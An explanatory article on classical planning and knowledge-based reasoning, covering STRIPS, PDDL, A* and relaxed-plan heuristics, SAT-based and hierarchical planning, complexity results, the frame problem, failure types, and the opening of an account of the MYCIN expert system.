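# Classical planning and knowledge-based reasoning: how they decide without learning from data, and how their risks differ from those of learned systems

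## Three ways for a machine to decide

Automated planning and knowledge-based reasoning are two of the oldest branches of artificial intelligence (AI). A planning program receives a description of some part of the world, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A knowledge-based system stores what people know about a subject in a knowledge base of explicit statements, such as medical rules or the physics of a machine. A general procedure, called the inference engine, derives conclusions from these statements. Statistical learners, the systems behind most well-known AI products, instead get their behaviour from fitting adjustable numbers to data or to rewarded experience.

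The written description is the domain model. It lists the possible states of the part of the world it covers and the available actions with their effects, or it describes how the components behave. A plan is a sequence of actions that, according to the domain model, turns the starting state into one that satisfies the goal. The simplest planners, called classical planners, assume that the starting state is known, that the effect of every action is certain, and that only these actions change the world.

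Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, traces the split between what he calls learners and solvers to the 1980s. The AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen, and researchers increasingly turned to general algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. Both kinds of program came out of this shift, and both compute a function f that maps an input x to an output f(x). A learner derives f from data or experience and then applies it. A solver uses a model to compute f(x) for each input as it arrives, without any training. Classical planners are solvers, as are many of the engines that draw conclusions from stated knowledge.

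### One valve, decided three ways

Suppose a pump pushes cooling water through a main valve into a pipe that serves a machine. A backup pump and a backup valve can feed the same pipe. The reading on the pressure gauge falls. Should the controller open the backup valve?

To restore normal water pressure with a backup pump, a planner needs a domain model with three actions and three changeable facts: whether the pressure is low or normal, whether the backup pump is on, and whether the backup valve is open. Starting the pump requires that it be off, and stopping it requires that it be on. Opening the valve requires that the pump be on, since water would otherwise drain backwards, and its stated effects are an open valve and normal pressure. In the starting state, the only possible action is to start the pump. The program can then stop the pump, which leads back to a state it has already examined,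 or open the valve, which produces normal pressure and satisfies the goal. The plan is to start the pump and then open the valve. The program derives this plan from the separate descriptions of the actions, without anyone having written the procedure down.

A reasoning program can instead start by working out why the reading fell. Its knowledge base might contain the rules that a running pump behind an open valve drives water through the pipe, that a leak raises the flow, and that a working gauge shows the true pressure. The main pump is running, the gauge reads low and a flow meter reads zero. A leak would have raised the flow and a broken gauge would have left it normal, so neither explains the zero reading. A main valve stuck shut explains both readings. (Two broken instruments would too, so such programs also need some preference for fewer or likelier faults.) One more rule, to open the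 backup valve when the main valve is stuck shut, turns the diagnosis into a decision. If the flow meter had shown normal flow, the same rules would have indicated a broken gauge, and opening the backup valve would have overloaded a healthy pipe.

A learned controller is built from records rather than from an account of pumps and valves. The records might cover several thousand past pressure drops, each with its readings and a note of whether the backup turned out to be necessary. Training adjusts the numbers inside a function until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Given new readings, the function might return a probability of 0.2 that the backup is necessary. Dietterich (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning*, turns such a probability into a decision by choosing the option k with the smallest expected cost, which is the sum of P(y | x) × C(k, y) over every possible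 true condition y. Here x stands for the readings and C(k, y) for the cost of choosing k when y is the case. If an uncooled machine costs 100 and a needless opening costs 10, opening the valve has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and leaving it shut has one of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the controller opens the valve. Dietterich regards this formula as an extremely simple inference engine, so even this controller does a little reasoning with the learned function's output. Many learned controllers skip this step and return "open" or "shut" directly.

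All three controllers open the valve, but they need different things beforehand and do their computing at different times. Geffner reports that DQN, a neural network trained by playing, and IW(1), a planner, performed comparably well on Atari video games. DQN needed a great deal of training data and time but then played very fast, while IW(1) needed no training but took about half a second per move. IW(1) tried out moves in a simulator and kept its search small by discarding every state that contained nothing new. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. A program with a model can plan ahead but needs knowledge of its environment, while one without a model can act without that knowledge but has to explore. Exploring is harmless in a video game, but in the cooling plant it would mean opening valves to see what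 happens.

### Planning, reasoning and systems that do both

Planning finds actions that reach the goal, while reasoning, in the narrower sense, works out what is true given what one knows. The valve example shows why a working system tends to need both. The planner took "pressure low" as its starting state, which would have been false if the gauge had been broken. A classical planner needs a starting state before it can begin, and a program that reasons about faults can establish one. In the standard picture of an AI agent that Dietterich sets out, a single inference engine does both jobs, using one knowledge base to answer queries and choose actions.

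Geffner discusses a textbook puzzle in which the two are hard to separate. An agent has to fetch gold from a grid that also contains pits and a monster, all in unknown positions. It senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster. To move safely, the agent must keep track of what its observations imply about the hidden squares, and it must pick moves that either reach the gold or yield useful information. One method that Geffner helped to develop converts the puzzle into a classical planning problem by optimistically assuming that the planner can choose what each act of sensing will reveal. The agent follows the resulting plan until an observation contradicts a prediction, then adds the observed facts and plans again. This method solved 15-by-15 grids consistently and fast.

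### What "without data statistics" means

People often describe planners and knowledge-based systems as working without data statistics. The phrase refers to how the program reaches its decision, and numbers in its model may still come from data. Dietterich allows a knowledge base to hold hard constraints (people have no more than two legs) alongside probability distributions, such as the heights of a population with a mean of 176 cm, which somebody must have measured. A model of the cooling plant could likewise contain the tested output of the backup pump and the manufacturer's estimate of how often a valve sticks. The controller would still derive its decision from those statements, rather than by fitting a function to examples of earlier decisions.

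If the operators' goal changes and they now want the pipe drained, they can give the planner the new goal and run it again, provided that its model covers draining. A function fitted to records of when the backup was necessary can't be used for draining without new records. Dietterich counts being able to reuse knowledge for a new goal among the advantages of making it explicit, along with making it easier for people to understand and therefore to check.

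Some programs fall between these categories because they learn a model from data and then plan or reason with it. Their errors can come from the data as well as the search. As a rough guide, Oikonomou (2023), in *An Introduction to Planning in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that hand-written models make sense when people have accumulated a lot of knowledge about the domain, they can reason about it, and there is no large set of examples to learn from. A spacecraft's first flight fits that description well, but face recognition does not.

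### Sound and complete

The literature on planning and reasoning repeatedly discusses two guarantees, soundness and completeness. A method is sound if every answer it gives is correct according to the domain model, and complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. For a planner, soundness means that every plan it returns leads from the starting state to the goal if the actions have their stated effects. For an inference engine, soundness means that every conclusion follows from the knowledge base, and completeness means that the engine can derive everything that follows. Oikonomou remarks that people in machine learning do not discuss properties of this kind, and that the usual evidence there is a success rate on test examples. A separate program, called a validator, can also check a plan step by step to confirm that each action is possible when its turn comes.

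Both guarantees are relative to the domain model, not the world. Suppose the tank behind the backup pump is empty, and the model of the cooling plant doesn't include the tank. The plan is still correct according to the model and the planner is still sound, but the pipe stays dry when the plan is carried out.

Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, illustrate this with the most familiar exercise in the field, in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. In the standard description, the robot can pick up a block if its gripper is empty and nothing lies on top of the block. A real arm also needs a clear path to the block, which depends on where the robot stands, how its arm is shaped and how it grips. A plan that is correct in the model can therefore call for a movement that the robot cannot make. The standard description would be accurate,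 they note, for a robot that was infinitely tall, or one that hung from an infinitely high ceiling and picked things up by suction or magnets. Simplification can also turn a solvable real problem into a model with no solution. A complete planner will then report that no plan exists, which is true only of the model.

How much this matters depends on the setting. In *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lecture slides for a current textbook, Nau (2025) concedes that most real environments violate the assumptions of classical planning, but considers this acceptable if the resulting errors are infrequent and have no severe consequences. The slides list what can go wrong when a service robot carries out a plan: the gripper slips on a doorknob, the door is locked, a navigation error takes the robot to the wrong room, or somebody puts an object on the robot. Such events are mostly a nuisance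 for an office robot, but the cooling plant can tolerate fewer of them.

Complete algorithms can also be slow. Fifty facts that can each be true or false allow about 10^15 states, and Geffner notes that complete algorithms for classical planning need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Planners therefore use heuristics, quick estimates of the distance to the goal, to choose which states to explore first. These often help enormously, but a guarantee of eventually finding a plan is of little use to a controller that has only ten seconds.

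### Could choosing actions be pure reasoning?

Dietterich describes a "first principles" view of how to build an agent, in which the problem of choosing actions "can be solved purely by reasoning". If the agent knows what kinds of things exist, how they relate to each other, and which states of the world are desirable, a sufficiently powerful inference engine with enough computing power can work out the best action in any situation. The example is a doctor choosing a sequence of questions, tests and treatments. The right sequence can in principle be computed from the costs and effects of each step, the probabilities that connect diseases with symptoms, and the patient's preferences, for instance between quality and length of life.

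Dietterich finds two weaknesses in this view. First, the necessary inferences often take too much computation, particularly in the time available to act. Second, the knowledge base will be neither complete nor correct, because the process of acquiring knowledge is prone to error whether people write it down or a program learns it. A robust agent would have to account for the uncertainty of its own knowledge. Many expert systems, the knowledge-based advisers that companies and hospitals began to build in the 1970s and 1980s, did not, and Dietterich considers this one source of their brittleness.

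The alternative is to store a policy, which maps observations directly to actions. "If the pressure falls and the flow is zero, open the backup valve" is a small policy. One can think of it as the saved result of earlier reasoning, but Dietterich points out that in many applications people find it easier to state the policy than the knowledge that would justify it. Most machine learning at the time of the paper learned policies in this sense. Using a policy is faster than reasoning from an explicit model and requires fewer assumptions. The model's assumptions are always wrong to some extent, and when they are wrong enough, reasoning from it gives worse results than a directly fitted function.

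Faulty knowledge looks like the harder of the two weaknesses to fix, because better search cannot supply a fact or rule that is missing from the knowledge base. Better algorithms have at least partly reduced the other weakness, the amount of computation that inference requires. Geffner wrote in 2018 that planners tend to work well even on large classical problems.

### Five kinds of failure

When one of these systems goes wrong, it helps to ask where the mistake sits. There are five main possibilities.

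- Domain-model error: the written description is wrong or leaves something out. In a household task from *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), the planner reported that the problem was unsolvable because its model contained no action for starting the microwave.
- Goal error: the stated goal or constraints leave out something people care about. The cooling controller restores the pressure, exactly as its goal demands, while a technician has the pipe open for repair.
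- Search failure: the program finds no answer within the available time or memory, or its method skips possibilities. The optimistic planner that handled the hidden pits and monster does not solve every game of Minesweeper, because it tracks the hidden squares with a fast method that misses some valid conclusions.
- Implementation fault: there is an ordinary software bug in the program that plans, reasons or carries out the result. The plan is to open valve 3, and the code that sends the command opens valve 2.
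- Generalisation error: a learned system fails on inputs or in situations that its training did not prepare it for. Every pressure drop in the records came from a stuck valve, and today the pipe has burst.

Goal errors and implementation faults can affect any of the three controllers, but generalisation error occurs only in one that learns. Dietterich counts goals as part of the knowledge base, so his account has no separate category for goal errors. They should have one, because even a perfect description of the cooling plant would not protect the technician from a controller with the wrong goal.

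A missing precondition in the domain model is more dangerous than a missing action. People notice a missing action, as with the microwave, because the planner finds no plan. But if the model lacks a precondition, as with the robot arm and its blocked path, the planner returns a plan that looks fine until something tries to carry it out.

Repairing a faulty planning model is hard even when people know it is faulty. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested repair methods on 12 planning models that earlier researchers had deliberately damaged by adding or removing preconditions and effects at random. Each came with test plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a given step. A symbolic repair program looks for the smallest set of changes that satisfies every test, so its repairs are guaranteed to pass them all. But on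 average it recovered only 41 per cent of the true corrections, because many different small repairs can satisfy the same tests and the program ignores the meaning of names such as "load" or "truck". Its repairs therefore often left errors that the tests did not cover. The best language model, given only the damaged planning model, recovered 83 per cent of the corrections, largely by working out what the names implied, but it could not guarantee that its repairs would pass the tests. They passed 82 per cent overall and 6 per cent in one domain. When the prompt included the test plans, the best pass rate was 92 per cent.

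## A delivery problem solved by a classical planner

Much of the notation that planners use today goes back to a planner built for a robot. From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It could roll between rooms and push large boxes around. They nicknamed it Shakey because its camera shook so much when it moved. The Computer History Museum calls it the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented the planner they had developed for Shakey. The planner's name, also STRIPS, stands for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver.

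STRIPS described the rooms with a list of logical statements, such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at b". It described each of the robot's actions in three parts. For pushing an object from m to n, the precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The delete list contains the statements that stop being true, here that the robot and the object are at m. The add list contains those that become true, here that both are at n. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) consider this way of describing actions arguably STRIPS's key technical contribution. Later planners kept the three parts but dropped much of the logic around them.

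### Facts, actions and states

A planning problem in this style consists of a finite set of facts, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), added facts add(a) and deleted facts del(a). The action is possible in state s if s contains all of pre(a), and the next state is

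s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action removes the facts it deletes from the current state, puts in the facts it adds, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is a sequence of possible actions that ends in a state containing all the goal facts. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives a slightly more general definition, in which preconditions and goals may also require that a fact be false.

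Suppose there are two cities, A and B, one truck and one package. The truck is at B, the package is at A, and the goal is to get the package to B. Five facts, each true or false, describe the situation: truck at A, truck at B, package at A, package at B, and package in truck. There are three kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from x to y | truck at x | truck at x | truck at y |
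| Load at x | truck at x, package at x | package at x | package in truck |
| Unload at x | truck at x, package in truck | package in truck | package at x |

Five facts allow 2^5 = 32 combinations, but most make no sense, such as the truck being in both cities or in neither. The truck has two possible positions and the package has three, which leaves six sensible states, and all six are reachable from the starting state. Nothing in the model forbids the other 26 combinations, but these actions never produce them from that starting state, provided that the three lists are right.

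The shortest plan has four steps:

1. Drive from B to A. This deletes "truck at B" and adds "truck at A".
2. Load at A. This deletes "package at A" and adds "package in truck".
3. Drive from A to B. This deletes "truck at A" and adds "truck at B".
4. Unload at B. This deletes "package in truck" and adds "package at B", which is the goal.

No shorter plan exists, because the package has to be loaded and unloaded, and the truck has to drive the route in both directions.

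People usually write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation, which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed for the first international planning competition in 1998. The loading action looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (at ?p ?x))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?x))))
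```

The word "not" marks a fact that the action deletes. Words that begin with a question mark are placeholders for particular objects, so one description covers every package, truck and city. A separate file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, so the same model also works for tomorrow's deliveries.

### Searching forward

The simplest planner works out the result of each possible action in the starting state, then does the same for each new state, skipping any it has already examined. Breadth-first search examines all the states one step away before those two steps away, and so on, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. The delivery problem offers few choices. At the start the truck can only drive to A. There it can drive back, which leads to a state already examined, or load the package. The search reaches the goal without ever generating the sixth state, in which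 the package is at B and the truck is at A.

Fikes and Nilsson rejected this method for Shakey as impractical because the number of states grows too quickly when many actions are possible at once. STRIPS instead used a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, to try to prove the goal from the current statements. When the proof could not continue, STRIPS looked for an action whose added facts would let it continue, and made that action's preconditions the next goal. In the delivery problem, the missing fact is "package at B". Unloading at B would add that fact, but it requires the package to be in the truck. STRIPS therefore selects loading at A, which requires the truck to be at A, and then the first drive, which takes the truck there.

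Unloading at B also requires the truck to be at B. This is true when STRIPS first checks it but false after the drive to A, so the program has to detect the change and add the second drive, back to B. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge in the retrospective that choosing actions by their add lists alone is only a heuristic, since a chosen action may delete something the unfinished proof relied on.

Most of the planners discussed below went back to searching forward, with better guidance. The guidance comes in the form of an algorithm that also has its origins in the Shakey project, A* (pronounced "A star"). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it with the example of finding the shortest route on a road map. For each state n, the algorithm adds up two numbers:

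f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest way to n found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. On a road map, h(n) could be the straight-line distance to the destination. The algorithm keeps a list of open states, those it has reached but not yet explored, and proceeds as follows:

1. Put the starting state on the list.
2. Take the open state with the smallest f off the list.
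3. If it satisfies the goal, stop and trace the recorded steps back to the start.
4. Otherwise, work out the state that each possible action leads to, calculate f for it, and put it on the list if it is new or if this way of reaching it is cheaper than the earlier one. Then return to step 2.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a shortest path if h is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road between two cities can be shorter. An estimate of zero everywhere is also admissible, but it gives no guidance, so A* explores many more states.

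The proof can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 4 and A* is about to return one that costs 6. The finished plan has f = 6, since nothing remains to be done. A* has not yet followed the cheapest plan to its end, so some state along that plan must still be open and have been reached at the lowest possible cost. For this state, g is the true cost so far and h is at most the true remaining cost, so f is at most 4. A* would have picked this state in step 2 before the one with f = 6, so it cannot return the worse plan. If h were allowed to be too high, the state on the cheapest plan might have f = 9, and A* would return the plan that costs 6.

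### An estimate from an easier problem

Unlike a road map, a delivery problem in PDDL does not come with distances, but planners can estimate them from the action descriptions alone by treating actions as if they never delete facts. In this relaxed version, a fact that has become true stays true. After the truck drives from B to A, it is in both cities, so it can load the package at A and unload it at B without driving back. The relaxed plan has three steps, one fewer than the real plan.

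A shortest relaxed plan is never longer than a shortest real one. Take any real plan and carry it out in the relaxed problem. At every step, at least as many facts are true as in the real problem, so every action is still possible and the goal facts are true at the end. Every real plan is therefore also a relaxed plan, although there may be shorter relaxed plans that would not work in reality. This makes the length of the shortest relaxed plan an admissible estimate. (The argument assumes that preconditions and goals never require a fact to be false.) For the six states of the delivery problem, the numbers are:

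| Truck | Package | Steps really needed | Steps in the relaxed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| at B | at A | 4 | 3 |
| at A | at A | 3 | 3 |
| at A | in truck | 2 | 2 |
| at B | in truck | 1 | 1 |
| at B | at B | 0 | 0 |
| at A | at B | 0 | 0 |

With only two cities, the estimate doesn't shorten the search, because there is no wrong city to drive to. If we add 98 more cities, with a direct road between every pair, breadth-first search has to examine the result of driving the empty truck to each of them, and it explores more than 100 states before it finds the plan. If the truck first drives to a third city C, the relaxed problem from there takes four steps: drive to A, load, drive to B, unload. This gives f = 1 + 4 = 5. States along the right plan never have an f above 4, so A* explores four states before it reaches the goal, none of them with the truck in C or any of the other 97 added cities.

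*LeanPlan* (2026) describes a newer source of admissible estimates. A language model writes a heuristic for a particular kind of planning problem, together with a proof that it never overestimates. One way to prove this is to show that the estimate is zero in every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. The total cost of any plan must then be at least the starting estimate. In the table above, the estimates along the plan are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each action costs 1. The proof matters because a language model can easily write a formula that looks reasonable but is slightly too high in a few states. The planner would still return working plans, and nobody would notice from looking at them that shorter ones existed.

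Finding some relaxed plan is easy, but finding a shortest one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Bylander proved that this holds even when each action has one precondition, adds one fact and deletes nothing. One action may help with several goals at once, and it is hard to pick the smallest set of such actions. Many planners therefore use a relaxed plan that they can find quickly. The best-known early example is FF (Fast-Forward), which Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) describe in *The FF Planning System*. It outperformed all the other fully automatic planners at the 2000 planning competition. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), a paper about planning business processes, points out that FF's relaxed plan is not necessarily the shortest. Its estimate can therefore be too high, so FF cannot guarantee a shortest plan. Its plans are still correct according to the domain model, which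 is enough for many purposes.

### Planning as a satisfiability problem

Another approach uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true or false values for a logical formula's variables that make the whole formula true. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed this in 1992, and *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023), which applies it to a puzzle game, describes the standard method. The planner fixes a number of steps T and creates a variable for every fact at every moment and for every action at every step. With T = 4, the small delivery problem has 5 facts at 5 moments and 6 specific actions at 4 steps, which makes 49 variables. The formula requires that the starting facts hold at moment 0 and the goal at moment T, that an action's preconditions hold when it takes place and its effects hold one moment later, that a fact changes only if some action changes it, and that no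 more than one action takes place per step. The solver tries T = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the delivery problem, it finds no solution up to T = 3, which proves that no plan has three or fewer steps. At T = 4 it finds a solution, and the true action variables give the plan. These formulas can become very large. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (Filipe and Behnke, 2026) presents formulas whose size grows in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas earlier formulas of a similar compact type grew with the square of the length. The best version beat the previous state of the art at finding shortest plans for problems in which listing every specific action takes too much space.

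### Fifty packages

Suppose the delivery company has 10 trucks, 10 cities and 50 packages. Each truck can be in any city, and each package can be in any city or truck, so there are 10^10 × 20^50, or about 10^75, possible states. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about 10^66 seconds to examine them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The three action descriptions in the PDDL model stay the same, and only the list of objects grows. Filling in the placeholders in every possible way gives 900 specific drives, 5,000 loadings and 5,000 unloadings.

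Yet a plan for this problem is easy to find. One truck can deliver the packages in turn, taking at most four actions for each and 200 altogether. This plan is wasteful, because it leaves nine trucks idle and carries one package at a time, but it works. The number of states therefore shows how hopeless it would be to search them all, but it is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

The central theorem in Bylander's paper is that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (as its square or cube, for instance), however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Researchers generally assume that they are harder than the NP-complete problems and that no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time.

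The first part of the proof shows that limited memory is enough. With n facts there are at most 2^n states, and a plan that visits the same state twice can be shortened by cutting out the loop, so a shortest plan has fewer than 2^n steps. Such a plan may be far too long to write down. But to check for a route of at most N steps between two states, a program can try every possible halfway state and run the same check on each half of the route, reusing the same memory each time. It stores only a few states for each halving, and about n halvings are enough.

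In the second half, Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any problem in the class. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. If the tape has a limited length, the machine can be described as a planning problem. The facts record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its internal state, and the actions are the machine's individual operations. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore be a fast method for every problem a computer can solve in limited memory. The result holds even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, so keeping the action descriptions simple does not remove the difficulty.

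The theorem implies that, if the usual assumption is right, no general planner can guarantee an answer within a reasonable time on every model. Even writing out the answer may take too long. Moving a tower of 30 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes at least 1,073,741,823 moves. Any planner that controls something therefore needs a time limit and a safe action for when the time runs out. Running out of time is a search failure and does not show that no plan exists.

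The theorem concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't imply that the problems people have in practice are hard. Bylander's constructions resemble computers more than deliveries. The paper also identifies easy families of problems, including one that covers a slightly modified version of the block-stacking puzzle. You can always solve that puzzle by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up, although finding the shortest solution remains hard. Bylander called the results "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in any domain, but also suggested looking at average instead of worst-case running times, and cited an analysis in which most randomly drawn problems were easy to solve under certain assumptions. FF's success a few years later also suggests that many problems are easier than the worst case, though competition benchmarks aren't a random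 sample of what users need either.

### The frame problem

The rule for computing the next state leaves alone every fact that the action does not mention. This solved a problem that had held up earlier work. Before STRIPS, Cordell Green at SRI had built a planner that worked entirely by logical proof. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain that planner's main drawback in *STRIPS*, a technical note they wrote before the STRIPS program was finished. One had to state not only that the robot is at y after going from x to y, but also that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves, and likewise for every other relation that an action leaves unaffected. After each step, the program might then have to prove that a particular box had not moved. The difficulty of specifying what an action does not change became known as the frame problem.

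The problem with 50 packages has 1,100 facts and 10,900 specific actions, each of which changes two facts. Listing every fact that each action leaves unchanged would take about 12 million statements. General rules with placeholders can cover many cases at once, but the program still has to apply them after each action. STRIPS avoids this by assuming that an action changes only the facts its description says it changes. A SAT solver needs the unchanged facts to be stated. *A Preliminary Case Study of Planning With Complex Transitions* (2021) describes how the formula has to include explicit conditions that a variable keeps its value unless some action modifies it. A program can generate these conditions from the same three lists.

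The convention saves a lot of work, and it also changes the result of an omission. In Green's system, if someone forgot a statement about what stays the same, the program would be unable to prove that the package was still in the truck, and it might find no plan. In STRIPS, if someone forgets to list an effect, the planner treats the affected fact as unchanged and bases its plan on that error.

Suppose the delivery model omits the effect that driving from x to y deletes "truck at x". In the model, the truck is then at both A and B after the first drive, as in the relaxed problem, and the planner returns a three-step plan: drive to A, load at A, unload at B. In reality, the truck is still at A when it is told to unload at B. A validator that uses the same model will accept this plan, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose it over the correct one, which is a step longer.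 Searching for short or otherwise efficient plans tends to find ones that rely on such errors, because a missing effect or precondition often opens a shortcut.

Some effects are easy to overlook because they are indirect. From the positions of two boxes, STRIPS might derive that the boxes are next to each other and store this as a further statement. If the robot then pushes one box away, that statement must be deleted too, although someone describing a push is unlikely to think of it. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by recording which basic statements each derived one depended on, so that the program could detect when a derived statement was no longer supported. They also required the robot's movement action to delete any statement about which way the robot was facing. The 1970 note describes a deliberately cautious rule that might delete more than necessary to keep the model consistent.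 These measures only protect against effects that whoever wrote the model anticipated in some form. For example, a model that doesn't include temperature can't represent frozen fish thawing in the truck.

Fikes and Nilsson later wrote that the STRIPS solution to the frame problem was "vague and flawed". Many years passed before other researchers made the idea precise. STRIPS also assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions take no time, and that nothing changes except through the planned actions. Later planners can represent durations and limited resources such as fuel, but a classical planner still cannot allow for a colleague who moves the package while the truck is on the road.

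Shakey ran into these limits in real rooms. The state after an action often differed from the one the planner had predicted, because of faults in the model, the robot's movements or both. The SRI group wrote a program to monitor the execution of plans. For each point in a plan, it worked out which facts had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed. In the delivery problem, the only requirement before the second drive is that the truck is at A with the package in it. After each action, the monitor checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the conditions for the last step held, then those for the last two steps, and so on. It resumed the plan at the latest point whose conditions were satisfied. If the package has fallen out of the truck at A, the robot loads it again. If somebody else has already delivered it to B, the robot stops. If none of the conditions hold, the planner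 makes a new plan.

This is a sensible defence against many domain-model errors, because the robot can react without knowing why the world differs from the prediction. But Fikes and Nilsson point out that the monitor does not check whether the sensor readings are correct. If the camera misses a package that is already on board, the monitor will make the robot try to load it again. The monitor also checks only facts that appear in the model, so it does not help with the fish.

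### Adding knowledge of how tasks break down

A dispatcher at a delivery company does not search through 10^75 states. To deliver a package, one sends a truck to where it is, loads it, drives to the destination and unloads it. Hierarchical planners let people write down this sort of knowledge. In addition to the actions, their model contains methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller tasks. Barták (2026), in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*, writes a method as

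T → T1, ..., Tn [C]

where T is the task, T1 to Tn are the subtasks, and C holds further conditions, for instance on their order. The task "deliver package p to y" could break down into "move the truck to x", "load p at x", "move the truck to y" and "unload p at y", on condition that p is at x. "Move" may in turn break down into one drive to a neighbouring city and another "move" for the rest of the way, with an empty version for when the truck has already arrived. The planner continues until only actions remain, and it also has to make sure that the preconditions of every action are satisfied.

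This still involves search, because a task can have several methods and the steps of different tasks can interleave. Barták gives the example of a robot that has to deliver two objects and picks up the second while still carrying the first, so that work done for one delivery helps with the other. In general, the problem is harder than classical planning, because no program can decide for every hierarchical problem whether a plan exists. A classical problem has a finite number of states, but because "move" can contain another "move", the list of unfinished tasks can grow without limit. Barták remarks that this goes against the intuition that a hierarchy makes planning easier. In practice, a good set of methods does speed up planning greatly, since the planner considers only the action sequences that the methods allow.

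In 2001, supporters of hierarchical planning argued for it mainly on practical grounds. Planners that worked from action descriptions alone were solving delivery problems with 9 packages, 5 trucks, 2 aeroplanes and 15 locations, and even a realistic number of locations would have been too many for them. Hierarchical planners were handling thousands of objects in military planning, and others were working out how to contain oil spills. They also argued that people could follow and steer a hierarchical planner more easily because it used the same intermediate goals as they did, such as protecting a particular stretch of coast. They admitted that the models took a lot of work, and that a planner might fail when the problem changed slightly.

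Barták's 2026 argument puts more weight on trust. A hierarchical planner can return the tree of tasks and subtasks along with its plan, so a person can look up which task each action serves. Part of the argument rests on evidence that learned systems plan badly, from a 2023 study of language models and a 2020 railway scheduling contest in which search methods beat reinforcement learning. Learned systems have changed a great deal since then. But the point about explanations does not depend on those results, because a system can plan well and still give no reliable account of why it chose an action.

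Checking a plan against a hierarchy is harder than checking it against a list of actions. For a list of actions, a validator such as VAL only has to simulate the plan from the starting state. To confirm that the plan also follows from the methods, a program has to find a tree of tasks that produces exactly these actions, which is NP-hard. The check is much easier if the planner outputs its tree along with the plan.

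Methods also limit which plans a hierarchical planner can find. Suppose one truck operates only in the north, another only in the south, and both can reach a depot in the middle. A classical planner finds the relay through the depot using only the descriptions of driving, loading and unloading. A hierarchical planner whose only delivery method uses a single truck will report that no plan exists. This restriction can be useful where people want to rule out improvisation, because the planner never produces a sequence of actions that no method allows. Barták describes a variant that may insert actions from outside the methods when needed, which restores some flexibility but gives up some control.

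The biggest obstacle in 2026, as in 2001, is that somebody has to write the methods. Barták calls this the knowledge acquisition gap and proposes that programs should help close it by starting from a rough or even empty model and correcting it with examples of good plans. If a working validator rejects a plan that people know to be good, the mistake must be in the model. Examples can expose errors this way but can't show that none remain, and Barták knows of no formal definition of a correct hierarchical model.

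## MYCIN: choosing antibiotics from doctors' rules

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on it in 1972. It first covered bacterial infections of the blood, and later also meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Like the hierarchical planners, it depended on people writing down how they did their work. Its if-then rules, which drew mainly on the experience of specialists in infectious diseases, grew from 200 in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the project's experiments, including some that had failed, in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*.

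Doctors often have to treat a severe infection before the laboratory results arrive. The evidence from the first day or two rarely identifies the organism, so they choose drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous candidates. MYCIN did the same, working from a list of 120 organisms.

### From the question back to the facts

Every consultation starts from a single goal rule: if some organism requires treatment, list the drugs that may work against it and choose the best (Shortliffe, 1976, *Details of the Consultation System*). To find out whether the rule applies, the program looks for other rules with conclusions about the need for treatment. Under one such rule, an organism that is causing significant disease requires treatment. Under another, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule infers which part of the body a sample came from, so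 the program asks the doctor. Working back from a goal to the facts that would establish it is called backward chaining. STRIPS chose its actions in a similar way.

The program asks the doctor for laboratory results straight away and tries to infer them only if the doctor doesn't have them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug worked, it tries its rules first and asks the doctor only if the rules give no answer.

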